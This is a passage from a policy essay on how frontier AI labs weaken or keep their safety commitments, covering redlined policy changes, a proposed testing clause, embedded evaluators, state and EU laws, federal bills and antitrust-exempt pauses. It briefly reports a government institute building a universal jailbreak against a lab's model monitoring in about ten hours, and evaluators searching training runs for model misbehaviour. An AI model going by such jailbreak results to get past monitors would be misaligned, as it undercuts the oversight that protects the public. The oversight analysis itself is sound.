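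Any word processor can produce a redline, so making one takes almost no effort. Zhu found that Anthropic had published redlines for five revisions of its policy, while xAI had given no account of any of its four. A redline would have shown that Google had narrowed its duty to reassess updated models, a change the company obscured in its changelog with a phrase about "more detail". But a redline marks every altered word, important or not, and after a complete rewrite nearly the whole page is marked.

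Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every change to a commitment. They could still weaken a promise, but they would have to do so publicly. In his sample, readers could identify more of the changes when a developer listed more separate items. Whether the developer used prose or a list made no clear difference. Old versions also have to stay available. Developers replaced nine files at the same web address or under the same version label, with no new version number. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can see the changes it lists but can't check them.

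Competitor clauses need the most revision. OpenAI decides when its own clause applies, and can bypass it through ordinary reviews. A stronger clause would have a measurable trigger, an outside panel to decide when it applies, and an expiry date. It would also have to be the only way a lab could lower a safeguard in response to a rival's model. The panel would cost money and take weeks to reach a decision, and a lab could try to fill it with friends.

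### A model clause

The five changes fit into a short clause:

> 1. The company will not offer a new or materially stronger model to the public until outside testers have had the final version for 20 working days. On the day of release, it will publish the date testers received the model and a list of the tests.
> 2. Each model's release follows the version of this policy in force when its training began, except that stricter later versions apply at once.
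> 3. Any change to this policy, or new interpretation of it, that weakens a commitment takes effect 60 days after the company publishes it.
> 4. With every revision, the company will publish a marked-up copy showing the changes and a list of every changed commitment. It will keep all earlier versions online.
> 5. A panel whose members the company cannot dismiss may let it relax one safeguard against misuse if a rival's public model passes the same threshold test and testers can defeat that model's safeguards within two hours. Permission ends after 90 days. The company may not relax a safeguard because of a rival's model in any other case, and may never shorten the testing period in point 1 for that reason.

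The limit is two hours so that guarded models don't count as unguarded. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under a limit of a full working week, that model would have counted as unguarded, giving every competitor an excuse to weaken its own safety commitments.

The table shows how the clause would have applied to GPT-5.2, a model released under pressure. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro and ten days after Altman declared a code red. The date outside testers got the final model is not public, so the table uses three possible dates. Its day counts exclude weekends, Thanksgiving and Christmas Day.

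| Testers get the final model | Earliest release under the clause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November, when GPT-5.1 came out | 11 December | None |
| 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro came out | 17 December | 6 days |
| 1 December, when Altman declared the code red | 30 December | 19 days |

In the first row, the clause would not have delayed the launch. This case is possible because some customers had been trying the model for several weeks. The second row roughly matches the launch "later in December" that OpenAI had reportedly planned before it hurried. In every row, OpenAI would have had to publish the start date, so outsiders could now tell whether Gemini 3's release had shortened GPT-5.2's testing.

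If OpenAI had tried to loosen the clause on the day Gemini 3 came out, the notice period would have run until 17 January, and the new text still would not have covered GPT-5.2, which was already in training. The exception for competitors would not have helped either, because it does not shorten testing and OpenAI never argued that Gemini 3, though a commercial threat, was dangerous and lacked safeguards.

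However, the clause has no penalty. OpenAI could have ignored it on 2 December and, if anyone had found out, faced only some bad press.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could catch a lab breaking its safety commitments, since their job includes checking that it keeps them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside assessors with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that month. An evaluator at OpenAI in May 2024 could have seen that invitations to GPT-4o's launch party went out before testing began.

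Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access in October. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

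Three weeks later, Anthropic used a much wider power, the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, so rivalry also limits what outsiders can publish about a lab. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and which conclusions rested on hidden evidence. Testing dates would be of little use to a competitor, so a lab could agree in advance never to cut them.

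OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. The terms for two of them are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
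| Main limits on publishing | Cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance (for the November assessment, cuts to any non-public information) | Cuts to confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Cuts to non-public information; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that takes no payment for the work, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat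 Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge.

Mowshowitz also describes the work of the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

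None of these evaluators has announced a power to delay a release. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He adds that METR's staff have social ties to lab employees that would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if labs give the findings little weight in their decisions.

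Transluce comes closest to being able to stop a release. It can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will also receive Transluce's findings in full. The committee has the authority to delay or halt a release, so the findings could stop one if they arrived in time and the committee acted on them.

Commitments would hold up better if evaluators could delay a launch by ten working days, once per model, when the lab had not finished a test it had promised. Evaluators would only have to judge whether the test was finished, not whether the model was dangerous. This would have given GPT-4o's testers two more weeks, regardless of what Murati decided about the launch date. A lab could respond by promising fewer tests or choosing friendlier evaluators, and it would sometimes lose ten days over a trivial omission.

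The timing of assessments also matters. Transluce's six weeks began in early December 2026, so they would be over before a surprise release in February. By contrast, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to launches, so a rival's release gives nobody a reason to rush it. OpenAI also wants evaluators to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is ordinary practice for security flaws, but it could also keep an awkward finding from the public until after the launch.

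### Laws that hold a lab to its own framework

A lab can't cancel a statute the way it can cancel an evaluator's contract. Three American states have passed laws on frontier labs, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with its AI Act.

| | In force from | Duties that bear on a rushed release |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model by the time it launches |
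| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Keep a framework; send each update to the EU's AI Office; give outside testers enough time |

California's law requires a report by launch, so Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have violated it had it been in force. The law also covers substantially modified models, so whether it applied to the February 2026 Deep Think update depends on how substantial that change was. The dispute over Google's own framework depends on a similar question.

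The duties to explain changes are weaker than they look. A California developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification, so the public may not learn of a weakened commitment until a month after it takes effect. European signatories must send each update to the AI Office. Zhu points out that neither system requires a list of every change. A company can therefore justify a revision at length but omit changes it would rather not discuss.

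SB 53 does not specify how long testing must last. The EU code comes closest, with 20 working days. Illinois was the first state to require audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit can show that a lab skipped tests before a launch, but it won't stop the launch.

Penalties in California and New York are small. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, and only its Attorney General can bring a case. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers. After its rival's release, the invented lab gained $240 million by skipping a month of testing, because the test would have cost it $340 million and saved it $100 million. A $1 million fine would have reduced that gain to $239 million.

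The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million. The expected fine would exceed the $240 million if the lab thought its chance of paying the full amount was above 40%.

Making labs follow frameworks they write themselves also gives them a reason to make vague promises. Suppose a lab launches six models a year and expects to be late with one test. If its framework promises 20 working days for testing, it can expect one violation a year, along with a fine, an investigation and headlines. If the framework promises "adequate time", it can expect none, even though it tests every model for just as long. Its lawyers will advise it to delete the number, which will leave an auditor with little to measure.

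Some labs already behave this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Anthropic also keeps a separate document for the law. Anyone who wants to bring a case like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex must now first establish which document is legally binding. xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying six months after the law took effect. But Zhu found that labs weakened their commitments about as often before the law as after it, so the counts don't yet show that the law made things worse.

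Lawmakers could avoid the problem by putting the minimum into law. If a statute required 20 working days of testing, a lab would gain nothing by deleting that promise from its framework, and any further promises could stay voluntary. But legislators would have to choose the number, and they know less about testing than the labs do.

### Rules that bind every rival

Even a strict state law puts a lab at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't have to follow it. But if two labs finish equally good models in the same week and both must test for another month, neither loses customers to the other. The month costs each of them about $40 million, as it did before the rival's release. A lab that finishes a month late will still lose customers, but it can't catch up by skipping the tests.

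Amodei wants federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

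The speed limit, the wait of 60 to 90 days, would make a surprise release less frightening, because a rival with a significantly more powerful model could not immediately use it to pull further ahead. But it would not lengthen testing before a public launch, so GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 could still have come out on the days they did. For launches, the principle on testing matters more. A lab could also evade the wait by arguing that a new model is not significantly more powerful, or by releasing improvements in small steps.

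OpenAI's proposal for common limits would restrain development more directly. It relies partly on how well a model predicts text, which labs can measure early and often. But labs improve models a great deal after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, and a limit based on text prediction could miss much of that improvement, even if the measure were corrected for differences between models' tokens. The "other measurements" that Pachocki mentioned would have to cover it.

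Companies have so far agreed to much less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Congress is considering stronger proposals. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

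- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Schiff's bill would change the most cases, because a lab that needs approval can't bring a launch forward on its own. It would also give officials a power they could use unevenly. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a flaw that Anthropic argued other companies' models shared.

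Labs could also agree among themselves to wait, if antitrust law let them. Felstead lists possible forms of cooperation, from shared testing and incident reports to an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Such a pause restricts output, as a cartel does, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter labs. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. Felstead suggests new laws modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing.

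Under one of those laws, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint project are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. An agreed pause is not research, so it would need its own exemption. With that exemption, OpenAI could have asked Google and Anthropic in August 2026 to hold comparable models to the same security controls as Astra. To keep labs from delaying a cheaper model in the name of safety, the exemption should cover test periods, thresholds and incidents but not prices or customers, and the labs should have to publish every agreement.

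### Objections to common rules

Leaders in a race have an interest in rules that keep everyone in their current positions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning. This conflict of interest is a strong objection to private agreements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which labs already share some safety information, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A pause agreed there would suit companies that already have products to sell. The objection is weaker against public law, which can exempt small firms. New York's act, for example, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

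Foreign developers are harder to deal with, because no American rule would have delayed DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose an American lab has a six-month lead and builds a new generation of models every six months. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, a foreign rival that kept its old pace would catch up after two generations. That is the worst case, because labs can do other work while they wait. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China by other means and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips, as well as cooperation with China on safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a joint hotline for AI incidents.

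His reply is plausible if the lead is real. It is less convincing about the danger from open weights, because a freely available model can spread dangerous abilities without being the best in the world. Common rules would still reduce the danger from the strongest models and give labs fewer excuses to cut their own testing.

Rules also become outdated. A statute that named the quick biology tests Anthropic once relied on would now be useless. Fixed periods become less suitable too, because a 60-day wait sets a lab back further as progress speeds up, while human trials still take just as long.

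Congress could write the duties into law, leave the tests and the number of days to a regulator, and make those details expire every two years unless the regulator renews them based on current evidence. Labs would lobby at each renewal and would probably find it easiest to win just after a foreign rival's surprise release.
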